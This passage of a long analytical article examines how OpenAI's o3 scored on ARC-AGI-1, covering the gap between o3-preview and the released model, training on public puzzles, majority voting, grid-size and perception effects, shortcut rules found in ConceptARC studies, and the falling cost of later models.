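| o4-mini | 29 | 89% | 58.7% | about 46% |

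The last column is based on the assumption that each model solved as many of its early puzzles in June as in April. If so, o3 solved about 30 of the 37 early puzzles and 30 of the other 63. The June figures could be slightly low, because ARC Prize still reported timeouts at high effort and didn't say how many answers came back.

ARC Prize couldn't correct the April result by marking the missing answers wrong, as it does on its leaderboard. That rule lowers a model's score by at most seven points when seven answers are missing. With 63 missing, o3 would have scored about 30 percent at high effort, below its score at low effort.

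### The differences OpenAI confirmed

OpenAI told ARC Prize that the two models differed in several ways. The table lists the differences, with a judgement of how each would probably affect the released model's score.

| | o3-preview | Released o3 | Probable effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Never released | A different model | Unknown |
| Input | Text only | Text and images | Small, since ARC Prize poses the puzzles as text |
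| Compute per answer | A level that OpenAI did not put on sale | Less | Lower |
| ARC training | Part of the public puzzles | None directly | Lower |
| Tuning | Not described | For chat and products | Either way |

OpenAI has said very little about what "a different model" means. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that the released o3 has a different architecture and is smaller. ARC Prize's April post mentions neither. Dataconomy quotes ARC Prize's account as saying the compute tiers were smaller, which means the model did less computing for each answer. The Decoder may have misread a statement about compute as one about size. Using a smaller model would be a natural way to cut costs, but there is no good evidence that OpenAI did.

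According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said that the company had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use and had made it cheaper to run. Zhou acknowledged that its scores might differ from those of the December version as a result.

o3 had a similar drop on FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI said in December that o3 could answer about 25 percent of them, and Epoch AI measured about 10 percent for the released model, as Dataconomy reports. Mark Chen had said that the December figure came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and OpenAI had also published a lower figure that roughly matched Epoch AI's. The two tests used different versions of the problem set, so the comparison is loose. But training on coloured grids is unlikely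 to help much with advanced mathematics, so the released o3 could probably have lost ground on ARC-AGI-1 even if neither model had trained on the puzzles.

OpenAI changed all of these things at once, so no one can tell from the single gap in scores how much each change contributed. Measuring the effect of the ARC training would require two models that differed only in that training, and measuring the effect of compute would require one model run at both levels. ARC Prize had neither comparison. The effects may not simply add up, because a model trained on the puzzles might gain more from extra compute than one that wasn't.

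### One answer and a vote over six

The comparison is more confusing because "low" meant six samples per puzzle in the December test and a short chain of thought in the April test. The Decoder set o3-preview's "low compute" score of 76 percent beside the released o3's 41 percent at "low", as though OpenAI had used the same setting. ARC Prize later explained that o3-preview had a separate setting for the number of samples, in addition to the usual one for effort.

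ARC Prize has not said what effort setting o3-preview used. o3-preview's attempts averaged about 56,000 tokens, which suggests high effort, so the closest match is probably the released o3's 60.8 percent at high effort. The gap between those two scores is 15 points, less than half the 35 points between the two "low" scores.

The six samples would have given o3-preview an advantage even if the two models had been identical. Suppose that a model's wrong answers to a puzzle are all different and that it may submit two guesses. Its chance of solving the puzzle depends on how it uses them:

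| Chance that one attempt is right | One attempt | Two attempts, both submitted | Six attempts, two most common submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 23% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% | 68% |
| 60% | 60% | 84% | 97% |

If two answers tie in the last column, the model picks between them at random. On a puzzle the model gets right 30 percent of the time, voting raises the chance of solving it by 17 points over two separate attempts. The gain is much smaller on puzzles the model nearly always or almost never solves, and voting can lower the chance when the model keeps making the same mistake. The average gain across a hundred puzzles would therefore be smaller than 17 points, but it could still account for a good part of the gap.

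The released o3 also used fewer tokens per puzzle in total. The June costs appear to use OpenAI's reduced price of $8 per million tokens, since o3 cost less per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle at high effort in June than it had at medium effort in April. At that price, $0.50 buys about 62,000 tokens. The low-compute run used 335,000 tokens per puzzle, more than five times as many.

The released o3 scored about 20 points higher at high effort than at low effort, which shows that longer reasoning can affect scores as much as the difference between the two models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* warns that when systems use different amounts of compute per answer, their scores alone don't show which is more intelligent.

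The o3-pro result is slight evidence for the other side. Nathan Lambert understood o1 pro to choose its answer by voting among parallel attempts. If o3-pro does the same, voting did not measurably improve on the released o3's score. But OpenAI has not said how o3-pro works, and a slower model would also have been more likely to time out.

### What OpenAI disclosed about the training

The other likely cause of the gap is training on ARC puzzles. In the December post, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75 percent of the public training set, or 300 of its 400 puzzles. OpenAI shared no further details. ARC Prize labeled the o3 scores "tuned" in the post, as did Mike Knoop in his list of results, which Interconnects reproduces. No other model on the list has that label.

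ARC Prize's April post gives a different description. It reports that o3-preview's training included 75 percent of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", and The Decoder repeated this wording. ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 puzzles, of which 800 are public:

```
75% of the public training set      300 puzzles, none from the evaluation set
75% of all public puzzles           600 puzzles, at least 200 from the evaluation set
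75% of all ARC-AGI-1 puzzles        750 puzzles, at least 350 from outside the training set
```

The difference matters because the public evaluation set is supposed to contain puzzles the solver hasn't practised on. If OpenAI had trained on half of it or more, o3-preview's scores of 82.8 and 91.5 percent on that set would be nearly worthless. The semi-private scores would also be less impressive, because the model would have practised on harder puzzles.

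The December wording is almost certainly correct. It is more specific, and *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* gives the same figure of 300 out of 400. An OpenAI staff member also described the material as a subset of the public training set. The April wording has the same percentage, so it is probably a looser statement of the same fact. The scores fit this reading too. In the low-compute runs, o3-preview scored only 7 points higher on the public evaluation set than on the semi-private one, and the public puzzles are easier.

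### Whether there was a special ARC version

Many people took "tuned" to mean that OpenAI had made a special version of o3 for the test. Developers often do this by fine-tuning, which means giving a finished model extra training on one kind of task. The fine-tuned copy may do well on that task and worse on others. If OpenAI had done this, people could have learned little from the ARC-AGI score about the model that scored well in coding and mathematics.

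OpenAI's researchers denied tuning o3 specifically for the test. One wrote that the model used for all the o3 tests was "fully general" and that the ARC puzzles were "a tiny fraction of the broader o3 train distribution". The researcher added that OpenAI had not further fine-tuned the final version for particular subjects. Sam Altman had called the test an awesome benchmark on the livestream and seemed to say that OpenAI had done no specific work for it.

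Chollet wrote that OpenAI had adapted the model to ARC-AGI with the public training puzzles, and that those puzzles exist for that purpose. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had not generated artificial ARC puzzles to train it on. This is compatible with the denials, since there was only one o3-preview and ARC puzzles were among the many things OpenAI had trained it on.

The statements leave open how OpenAI used the puzzles. Training data can include them in pretraining, where a model learns to predict text and sees each puzzle with its answer perhaps a few times, or in reinforcement learning, where it attempts each puzzle repeatedly. At a hundred attempts each, 300 puzzles would give 30,000 practice runs. The model could learn useful habits from these, such as checking a rule against every example.

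Readers at the time couldn't tell which it was. In *o3*, the post that opened the LessWrong discussion, Zach Stein-Perlman first wrote that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning on the public ARC puzzles. He then added a correction saying it hadn't, but later withdrew the correction because he was confused. Melanie Mitchell wrote that OpenAI had fine-tuned o3 on the 300 puzzles, which OpenAI's researchers denied. The round figure of 75 percent suggests that OpenAI held back the other 100 puzzles to check the model's progress, but developers do that with either method.

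Three hundred small puzzles would be a "tiny fraction" of any modern model's training data, but they could still have a large effect on this test. The comparison models weren't completely new to ARC either. The public puzzles are on GitHub, and ARC Prize thought it likely that even the released o3 had picked up some of them indirectly. But OpenAI deliberately trained one model on the puzzles, while the others may have come across them in a mass of web text.

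OpenAI said that it had not trained the released o3 directly on any ARC-AGI data, including the training set. A developer can't easily remove 300 puzzles from a model that has already learned from them, so OpenAI must have built the released o3 either from a copy saved before it was trained on the ARC puzzles or in a separate training run. Either would fit OpenAI's statement that the two models were different, but it has not said which it did, or why it left the puzzles out the second time.

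### The argument over fairness

OpenAI did not break the test's rules by training on the public training puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* describes these puzzles as a way to show solvers the format and expose them to all the core-knowledge ideas they will need. The evaluation puzzles use those ideas in new rules, so a solver can't solve them by remembering training answers. The leading Kaggle teams of 2024 had also trained on the training puzzles, apparently much more heavily than OpenAI did.

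Most adults who try an ARC puzzle have seen similar puzzles before, and nobody thinks less of their reasoning because of it. If a model needs 300 examples to learn what sort of answer the test requires and then solves three quarters of a hidden set, it has still worked out many rules that it wasn't shown.

Mitchell objected to the rules themselves as well as to o3. As she read Chollet's 2019 paper, a solver "should not need extensive (or really any) training on the domain itself". For her, the point of the test was that a person can understand a new puzzle from a few examples and a basic grasp of objects, shapes and space. She had made the same complaint about the Kaggle winners. In a footnote about o3, she asked whether it could do as well without the ARC training.

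Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of claims about AI progress, was more concerned in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread* with how OpenAI had presented the result. He accepted that the test had followed its own rules, but wrote that an ordinary viewer of the livestream would have thought the model had seen only a few sample items before taking the test, as a person would. He also quoted Thom Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, who had hoped that a model approaching AGI would no longer need training on a specific task.

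Marcus is right that the comparison with people is uneven. The crowd workers who averaged 64.2 percent each got five puzzles, so they had practised on at most four before starting the last one, while o3-preview had trained on 300. It is harder to say how much this matters, since the workers also had a lifetime of experience with objects and space, which a language model has to get from text.

The unevenness matters more when o3 is compared with other models. The livestream chart that Willison described set o3's two scores beside o1 scores of 8 to 32 percent. It therefore compared a model trained on ARC puzzles with models that, as far as anyone has said, OpenAI had not deliberately trained on them. Marcus added that the chart left out other strong systems, including one from Jacob Andreas's laboratory at MIT that scored about halfway between o1 and o3.

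Comparing like with like makes the jump look smaller, although it is still large:

| Comparison on the semi-private set | Before o3 | o3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As on the livestream chart | o1, high: 32% | o3-preview, low-compute: 76% | 44 points |
| Both trained on ARC puzzles | The ARChitects: 56% | o3-preview, low-compute: 76% | 20 points |
| Neither trained on them directly | o1, high: 32% | Released o3, high: 61% | 29 points |

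These comparisons are imperfect. The ARChitects built their system for the contest, trained it far more heavily on ARC puzzles, and ran it on much less compute. The released o3 came out four months after o3-preview, so OpenAI had time to improve it in other ways. Still, the result in the last row is evidence against the view that o3 succeeded mostly through practice. The released o3 was an ordinary commercial product with no direct training on the puzzles, and it scored nearly twice as high as o1.

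In April, ARC Prize found o3's result at medium effort striking. It wrote that systems using a single chain of thought had tended to level off at around 30 percent, and that simply scaling up earlier models couldn't easily explain the result. It speculated that OpenAI might be using better sampling methods, but had no information about the model's design.

### The version nobody tested

Testing a version of o3-preview that had not been trained on ARC puzzles was the obvious way to settle the matter. Marcus reports that Chollet publicly agreed this would have been the best result to show. ARC Prize wrote in its December 2024 post that it had "not yet tested the ARC-untrained model", and it kept that sentence when it updated the post's prices a year later. No score for such a model has appeared, and only OpenAI could produce one.

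Some readers suspected that OpenAI had run this test and withheld a disappointing result, because they thought it would gladly have published a good one. But if the ARC puzzles were part of o3-preview's general training, as OpenAI's researchers said, there may have been no finished version trained without them. OpenAI would have had to repeat some of the training or use an earlier version that was worse in other ways too.

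The released o3 is the closest available comparison. Without direct ARC training, it closed about two thirds of the 44-point gap between o1 and the preview's low-compute run. The remaining 15 points reflect the combined effect of the preview's training on the 300 puzzles, its six-sample vote and its greater amount of reasoning, as well as the released model's tuning for products. Training on the puzzles may therefore have added only a few points. It could also have added more than 15, if other improvements to the released model hid part of the effect.

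## What o3's errors and stated rules show

The high-compute run failed 34 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles. ARC Prize called the failed puzzles "straightforward for humans" and asked readers for explanations that went beyond simple statistics such as grid size. One of the first detailed replies was still about grid size. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* (2024), Mikel Bober-Irizar, who had tested earlier language models on ARC and writes online as anokas, argued that o3 sometimes had more trouble with a puzzle's format than with its idea.

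### Large grids

Bober-Irizar sorted the puzzles by the total number of cells in their worked examples. Models before o3 did well on the smallest puzzles but struggled above about 512 cells. o3's limit was higher, at perhaps 4,096 cells. He sorted the results of LeGris and colleagues' crowd workers the same way and found that their success did not depend on puzzle size. o3 did better than the average worker on small puzzles and worse on the largest ones.

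Bober-Irizar acknowledges that some of the workers may have hurried to earn their fee. But hurrying would probably have hurt their results most on large grids, which take longest to fill in.

Grid size matters more to a language model because vertically adjacent cells can be as many as 60 tokens apart in the text, counting separators. A complete answer can take 1,800 tokens. In earlier work with GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA, Bober-Irizar had found that letting the models try each puzzle column by column as well as row by row could raise their scores up to twofold. He expected a smaller gain in models that write a chain of thought.

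He also tested the effect of size directly by duplicating every row and column of some puzzles, which makes the grid four times as big but hardly changes the idea. He had no access to o3, so he used o1-mini, a smaller relative of o1. Of 39 puzzles that o1-mini had solved at normal size, it solved only 8 when he enlarged them.

A little of that drop is due to chance, since o1-mini's answers vary from run to run. ARC Prize had recorded o1-mini as solving 57 puzzles, and it solved 39 of them (68 percent) on the first try when Bober-Irizar repeated the test. At that rate, it would solve about 27 of the 39 on another try at normal size, far more than eight, and probably more than 27 because it had already solved those puzzles twice.

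### How a size limit could exaggerate o3's gain

Most of the puzzles have around 1,024 cells in their examples, which puts them above the older models' limit and below o3's. A model that passes this threshold can gain a great deal at once, even if it reasons no better. In this invented example, both models solve 80 percent of the puzzles within their limit and none beyond it:

| Cells in the examples | Share of puzzles | Solved with a limit of 512 | Solved with a limit of 4,096 |
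|---|---|---|---|
| Under 512 | 25% | 80% | 80% |
| 512 to 4,096 | 65% | 0% | 80% |
| Over 4,096 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| All puzzles | 100% | 20% | 72% |

Bober-Irizar concluded that ARC-AGI might understate how well the older models could reason and overstate o3's improvement. He also raised the main objection to his argument, that a general intelligence ought to cope with a bigger grid. He had heard someone at a conference compare giving a language model a two-dimensional puzzle to asking a person to reason in four dimensions, and he thought the analogy was reasonable. But he left open whether the defect was in the test or in the model.

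The enlarged puzzles are good evidence that size held o1-mini back, but they don't show how much of o3's gain came from handling size better. That ability is also hard to separate from reasoning. Applying a rule across a thousand cells takes many correct steps in a row, and o3's long chains of thought probably help with that. A person who understood a rule but kept losing their place would get the same score as one who didn't know the rule, though most people would say only the second had failed to reason.

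### Slips that survive a vote

Bober-Irizar thought that o3 clearly had the right idea in several of its failures but skipped a row or produced a grid of the wrong size. In a couple of others, it failed to recognise an object spread over several rows.

Random mistakes in individual cells can't easily explain failures in the high-compute run if a majority vote chose its answers. If the model knew the rule and got each cell right 99 percent of the time, it would get a 400-cell grid right in about 18 of its 1,024 samples, or 1.8 percent. The mistakes would nearly always produce different wrong grids, so the right one would still win the vote. The argument doesn't hold for a 900-cell grid, where the right answer would probably not appear in any of the samples.

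So random copying errors could make the vote fail on the very largest grids. On smaller grids, the model more likely had the wrong rule or kept making the same mistake, perhaps dropping one of several identical rows.

### What other systems solved among the 34

Weaker systems solved some of the 34 puzzles that o3-preview had failed. In *Diverse Inference and Verification for Advanced Reasoning*, Drori, Longhitano and colleagues (2025) ran 16 models and methods on the 400 public puzzles, and between them these solved 9 of the 34, or 26.5 percent.

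Without o3, the same group solved 278 of the 400 puzzles, including about 73 percent of those o3-preview had solved and 26 percent of those o3-preview had failed. Most of o3-preview's failures were on puzzles that were also hard for other systems, but about a quarter seem to come from weaknesses that not every system shared.

The figure of nine is generous because Drori and colleagues counted a puzzle as solved if any of the 16 systems solved it. That gave the group at least 16 guesses, while the rules allow two. The best single system scored 53 percent on the whole set.

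The group also solved four of the five puzzles that defeated every crowd worker who tried them. Drori and colleagues describe these as puzzles that 948 humans could not solve, although only about ten people had tried each one. Still, a puzzle that is hard for people can be easier for machines, and vice versa.

### Asking the model for its rule

Bober-Irizar argued that a solver can understand a task correctly and still produce a wrong grid. A solver with a poor understanding can also sometimes produce the right grid, using a rule that works only by coincidence. Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what someone does on a test, from competence, which is the ability the test is supposed to measure.

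Beger, Yi and colleagues tried to measure both in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, first posted in October 2025 and since revised. A preliminary version, *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities*, covered only o3. Melanie Mitchell, a member of the team, had asked in December 2024 whether o3 could use the ideas behind the puzzles in other settings.

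Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles in the ARC format that Mitchell and two colleagues published in 2023. It covers 16 basic ideas, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", with ten puzzles per idea and three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 tests. The researchers gave each test to the released o3 once, with a prompt close to ARC Prize's, and asked for the output grid and a description of the rule. They did the same with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

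With text input at medium effort, o3 got 77.1 percent of the grids right. Gemini scored 66.0 percent and Claude 60.2 percent. When o3 could also run Python code, its score barely changed, at 75.6 percent. People in the 2023 study averaged 73 percent on their first attempt.

o3's lead over people is too small to mean much, because the standard error of its score is about 2 points. On a subset of 48 tests that the team ran three times, it averaged 74.3 percent. The similar averages also hide large differences between the ideas. With tools, o3 scored 80 percent on counting puzzles, against 61 percent for people, but only 47 percent on puzzles about cleaning up stray cells, against 89 percent.

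Grid size may be part of the reason. The answer to a counting puzzle is often a single short row, but in a clean-up puzzle the solver must remove the noise and copy the rest of the grid exactly. Beger and colleagues take this as a strong sign that models struggle to produce complex grids, which fits Bober-Irizar's earlier finding.

### Right answers from unintended rules

The team sorted the stated rules into three groups. An intended rule captures the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the worked examples but relies on a different idea, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit the examples. One person classified each rule and a second reviewed it. When four people independently classified a sample of 192 rules, pairs of them agreed about 85 percent of the time.

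A common kind of unintended rule uses the digits that stand for colours. The digits are arbitrary labels, so a colour numbered 8 is not "more" than one numbered 3. In a puzzle about above and below, o3 proposed finding the largest number in the grid and spreading it upwards over the other colour. The designers had meant the solver to notice which cell was the odd one out. By coincidence, the odd colour had the higher number in every worked example. Here is a much smaller invented puzzle with the same trap, in which 0 is the background:

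```
          Example 1     Example 2     Test

Input     3 0 3         0 2 2         6 0 6
          3 0 3         0 2 2         6 0 6
          3 0 8         0 5 2         4 0 6

Output    3 0 8         0 5 2         ? ? ?
          3 0 8         0 5 2         ? ? ?
          3 0 8         0 5 2         ? ? ?
```

Both rules fit every example. Under the intended rule, the odd cell's colour spreads up its column, so the left column of the test grid should become three 4s. Under the other rule, the colour with the largest number spreads, which here is 6. The only cells above any 6 are also 6s, so the grid stays the same, which is the wrong answer.

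Other unintended rules were long procedures. For a puzzle that asked for one copy of a repeated object, o3 described deleting the background cells, finding the shortest repeating stretch in each row, trimming the rows to match, then doing the same from top to bottom. This worked on the examples but had nothing to do with objects. Some rules listed a separate case for each example. In one puzzle, the only plausible answers were a line along the top or a line down the right side, so a model could be right about half the time by guessing.

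With text input and tools, about 27 percent of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The figure was the same for Gemini, about 19 percent for Claude, and about 7 percent for people. Without tools, o3's figure was 32 percent.

The published percentages also show how often each kind of rule led o3 to the right grid. Converted into numbers of tests, they give:

| o3's stated rule | Tests | Right grids | Success rate |
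|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 275 | 264 | 96% |
| Unintended, but fits the examples | 137 | 76 | 55% |
| Incorrect | 65 | 23 | 35% |
| Unclear or missing | 3 | 0 | – |

o3 almost never failed when it stated the intended rule, but it failed nearly half the time when it stated an unintended one, even though that rule fitted every example. The puzzles in the second row were probably harder to begin with, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Still, the table is good evidence against the objection that an unintended rule is just another way of seeing the puzzle, because many of these rules failed on the next grid.

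### How far the comparison with people can go

The gap between o3's 27 percent and people's 7 percent is less certain than it looks, because the team could not classify the rules for about 19 percent of people's correct answers. Those rules were missing or unclear. Leaving them out raises the human figure to 9 percent. Counting them all as bad rules would raise it to 26 percent, about the same as o3's, but it is very unlikely that all of them were bad, since an unclear description is often just a careless one. The 2023 study also collected no rules from people who got the grid wrong.

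People saw the puzzles as coloured pictures, so they could not have used the order of the digits. Nobody has tested whether people would find the same shortcuts in rows of numbers. Beger and colleagues reply that they were examining a different claim, made by others, that high scores on this text format are evidence that models use the humanlike ideas ARC was meant to test. The stated rules suggest that models often don't use those ideas.

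A model's stated rule may not describe how it found the answer, because the rule is part of its reply, not its chain of thought. The team checked whether each rule matched the grid given with it, and for o3 with text input, it did in 98 percent of the cases they could judge. This makes the rule a reasonable guide to the answer, though the model could have worked out the grid first and then written a rule to fit it.

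o3 also didn't always give the same kind of rule for the same puzzle. In the subset that the team ran three times, its rule fell into the same group every time in only 54 percent of the tests. Across all the text settings, it stated the intended rule at least once for 86 percent of the 480 tests. Its use of a shortcut on one attempt therefore doesn't show that the intended idea was beyond it.

That variation matters for the December 2024 scores, because o3-preview made at least six attempts at each puzzle. Attempts that use the intended rule will mostly produce the same grid, while different shortcuts will often produce different grids, so a vote could have filtered out many of the shortcuts. The team also did not test o3 at high effort, because its resources were limited, and more reasoning might have produced better rules. Neither the 27 percent nor the 55 percent is a figure for o3-preview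 on ARC-AGI-1.

### The same puzzles as pictures

When Beger and colleagues gave o3 the puzzles as images, its accuracy at medium effort fell from 77.1 to 5.6 percent. Python tools raised it to 29.2 percent, probably because o3 could use image-processing software to read the grids. But 40 percent of the rules it stated with those tools were the intended ones. On about one test in five, o3 stated the intended rule but got the grid wrong, so judging it by accuracy alone would miss cases where it understood the puzzle. The gap between rules and grids was larger for Gemini, which got 24 percent of the rules and 6 percent of the grids right.

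The models often misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place, or matched colours to the wrong numbers. The team found visual errors like these in about half of o3's answers to the image puzzles, even with tools. Judging by accuracy alone would overestimate the model's grasp of the ideas when it reads text and underestimate it when it reads images.

Even so, misreading the images can't explain the whole difference between the two formats. With text and tools, o3 stated the intended rule in 57 percent of the tests, compared with 40 percent with images. Some of that gap may come from misreading too, since a model that misreads the example grids is unlikely to find the right rule.

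### Replacing the digits with symbols

ConceptARC is not the test that made o3 famous, so Beger and colleagues added a small experiment on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0 and a question mark for 1. This changes nothing about the puzzles, because the digits were arbitrary in the first place. They tested GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, twice on each public evaluation set:

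| Puzzles | Run | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | First | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Second | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | First | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Second | 23.5% | 13.5% |

The drop of about 14 points on ARC-AGI-1 appeared in both runs and is too big to be chance. Beger and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 overfitted to the digits during training on ARC puzzles and may also use numerical shortcuts like those in ConceptARC.

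The reason could also be unrelated to ARC. Language models have been trained on far more tables of numbers than tables of punctuation marks, which may make digits easier for them to track. Testing a model on new puzzles in both formats, or replacing the digits with ten unrelated letters, would help tell these explanations apart.

GPT-5.2 still kept about four fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score in a format it had presumably never seen used for these puzzles, so most of its success did not depend on the digits. Nobody has published the same test for either version of o3, and o3-preview's deliberate training on 300 puzzles might have made it more sensitive to the change in format.

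### Separating seeing from reasoning

Other researchers have tried to measure how much of the difficulty is perception. Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, divided each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle into two jobs, finding the rule and applying it. They gave models the grids as text or as images at each stage and counted correct answers on the 400 public evaluation puzzles:

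| Model | Text for both jobs | Images to find the rule, text to apply it | Images for both jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5% | 13.5% | 6.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.25% | 38.75% | 23.75% |
| o4-mini | 42.5% | 45.5% | 25.0% |

Using images to find the rule raised every model's score by only 3 or 3.5 points, while using them to apply the rule lowered o4-mini's score by 20.5 points. In one puzzle, when GPT-4o was given the grids as text, it answered that the rule was to pick the most frequent number. When given images, it correctly answered that the rule was to keep the large connected blocks.

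These results count against the strongest version of Bober-Irizar's claim. o4-mini is a close relative of o3, and if text had obscured most of the rules, pictures should have helped it much more. But the model Zhang and colleagues used reads images poorly, so pictures couldn't give it anything like a person's view of the puzzle. The small gain is better seen as a minimum for what clearer perception might add.

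Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, make a stronger case that perception explains the failures. They had a model describe each image separately, so that it could not compare the examples and look for a rule. Then they gave the descriptions and the images to a model that had to solve the puzzle. On Mini-ARC, a set of smaller ARC-style puzzles, this raised GPT-4o's score from 8 to 20 percent. Scores on two other sets of visual puzzles rose by 11 and 12.5 points. The team also traced roughly 80 percent of the failures they read to perception.

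This evidence has less to do with o3's scores than the paper's title suggests. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and an older model on images, whereas o3-preview read the ARC puzzles as text. Describing a grid as "an L-shaped object near the corner" also does some of the abstraction for the solver, which no longer has to decide which cells belong together. Good descriptions weren't enough on their own, either. With descriptions written by o1, GPT-4o solved 32 percent of the Mini-ARC puzzles, while o1 by itself solved 52 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that o1 had trained on Mini-ARC, though better reasoning would also explain the gap.

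A third approach uses no language. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) treats each puzzle as turning one image into another. An image-processing network trained only on ARC data, with further training on each new puzzle's examples, scored 60.4 percent on ARC-AGI-1, close to the average for crowd workers. A network trained only on coloured grids can't have much general reasoning ability, so a score of around 60 percent doesn't prove that a language model has it either.

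### Two meanings of reasoning

If reasoning means working out a rule from a few examples and applying it to a new case, the ConceptARC results are fairly good evidence that o3 can do it. When o3 received the puzzles as text and could use tools, its stated rule fitted the worked examples in 412 of the 480 tests. Some of the best evidence comes from its strange rules, such as a procedure for finding the shortest repeating stretch in each row. ConceptARC had been public for two years, so o3 might have seen the puzzles in training, but a model that was only recalling answers would be unlikely to produce a rule like that.

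Mitchell and her colleagues use a more demanding meaning, in which a solver has to find the general idea behind a puzzle so that it can recognise that idea when the colours, sizes and positions change. o3 did this less reliably. A third of its rules that fitted the examples missed the intended idea, and those rules failed on nearly half of the test grids.

One reader of Bober-Irizar's post accepted that o3 doesn't solve the puzzles as people do and found the result more impressive for that reason, since the model lacks many of the built-in assumptions that help people. That is fair, but people also use those assumptions to recognise that an object matters and the number assigned to its colour doesn't. A solver without them will find more rules that fit a handful of examples by accident.

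Most ARC puzzles have only one test grid, so a shortcut that happens to work on it gets full marks. Test designers could catch more shortcuts by using several test grids per puzzle and choosing ones where the likely shortcuts give wrong answers, for instance by giving the odd cell a lower number than its neighbours.

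## Later models that match the score for a few dollars

In December 2025, a year after the o3 livestream, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per puzzle. The high-compute run of o3-preview had scored 87.5 percent at an estimated $4,560 per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* lists two cheaper results from early 2026, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's Gemini that reasons longer. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers a later Anthropic model, reports the lowest prices.

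| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, high-compute run | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 (estimate) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Early 2026 | about 96% | $7.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | Later in 2026 | 88.0% | $0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | Later in 2026 | 92.5% | $2.33 |

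The later scores are too close to rank most of these models, since the standard error of a 90 percent score on 100 puzzles is 3 points. But all of them at least match o3-preview. The closest match is Opus 4.8 on low effort, which costs less than the $2 to $5 that ARC Prize thought was the least it could pay a person. Chollet correctly expected o3's costs to fall quickly.

### The 390-fold claim

ARC Prize described the GPT-5.2 Pro result as a "~390X efficiency improvement in one year", in a post that Willison quotes. The figure comes from dividing $4,560 by $11.64. The first number is an estimate, and the ratio changes with it:

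| Price assumed for o3-preview, per million tokens | High-compute cost per puzzle | Divided by $11.64 |
|---|---|---|
| $60 (o1) | $3,420 | 294 |
| $600 (o1-pro) | $34,200 | 2,938 |
| $80 (o3-pro) | $4,560 | 392 |

ARC Prize had switched from o1-pro's price to o3-pro's only the day before. With o1-pro's price, the same post could have reported a 2,900-fold improvement.

The size of the price drop depends just as much on which o3 run is the starting point. At o3-pro's price, the low-compute run cost $27 per puzzle, so GPT-5.2 Pro was only 2.3 times cheaper, though it also scored 15 points higher. The remaining factor of about 170 in the 392-fold drop comes from the high-compute run making 1,024 attempts per puzzle instead of 6.

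*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* similarly says that the fall in cost "largely reflects reduced test-time parallelism", meaning fewer attempts side by side. But reaching 90 percent for $11.64 also required a better model, because cutting the number of attempts would have lowered o3-preview's score by up to 12 points.

A stronger reason to doubt the size of the gain is that nobody knows how many attempts o3-preview needed. If a vote among 100 samples would have reached the same score, o3-preview would have cost about $445 per puzzle, and the improvement would be 38-fold.

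Comparing two models that people could buy avoids both problems. Opus 4.8 on medium effort scored 91.5 percent for $0.91 per puzzle, about a thirteenth of what GPT-5.2 Pro had cost for roughly the same score less than a year earlier.

### How much is price and how much is computing

*OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cited ARC Prize's comparison as evidence of stark gains in "computational efficiency". But a ratio of two costs reflects both the number of tokens used and the price per token.

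The prices allow at least a rough separation. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* gives the price of the standard GPT-5.2 as $14 per million output tokens and describes the Pro version as significantly more expensive. Leaving aside the short prompt, $11.64 at $14 per million would buy about 830,000 tokens. At any higher price it buys fewer:

| Price of GPT-5.2 Pro, per million tokens | Tokens per puzzle | Reduction from o3-preview's 57 million | Share of the 392 due to price |
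|---|---|---|---|
| $14, the standard model's price | 831,000 | 69-fold | 5.7-fold |
| $80, o3-pro's price | 146,000 | 392-fold | none |
| $160, twice o3-pro's price | 73,000 | 784-fold | a doubling, which hides half the reduction |

The first row shows that OpenAI billed at least 69 times fewer tokens per puzzle for GPT-5.2 Pro than o3-preview wrote. That minimum doesn't depend on any guess about o3-preview's price. So most of the 390-fold drop in cost comes from fewer tokens, and a lower price per token explains at most a factor of six.

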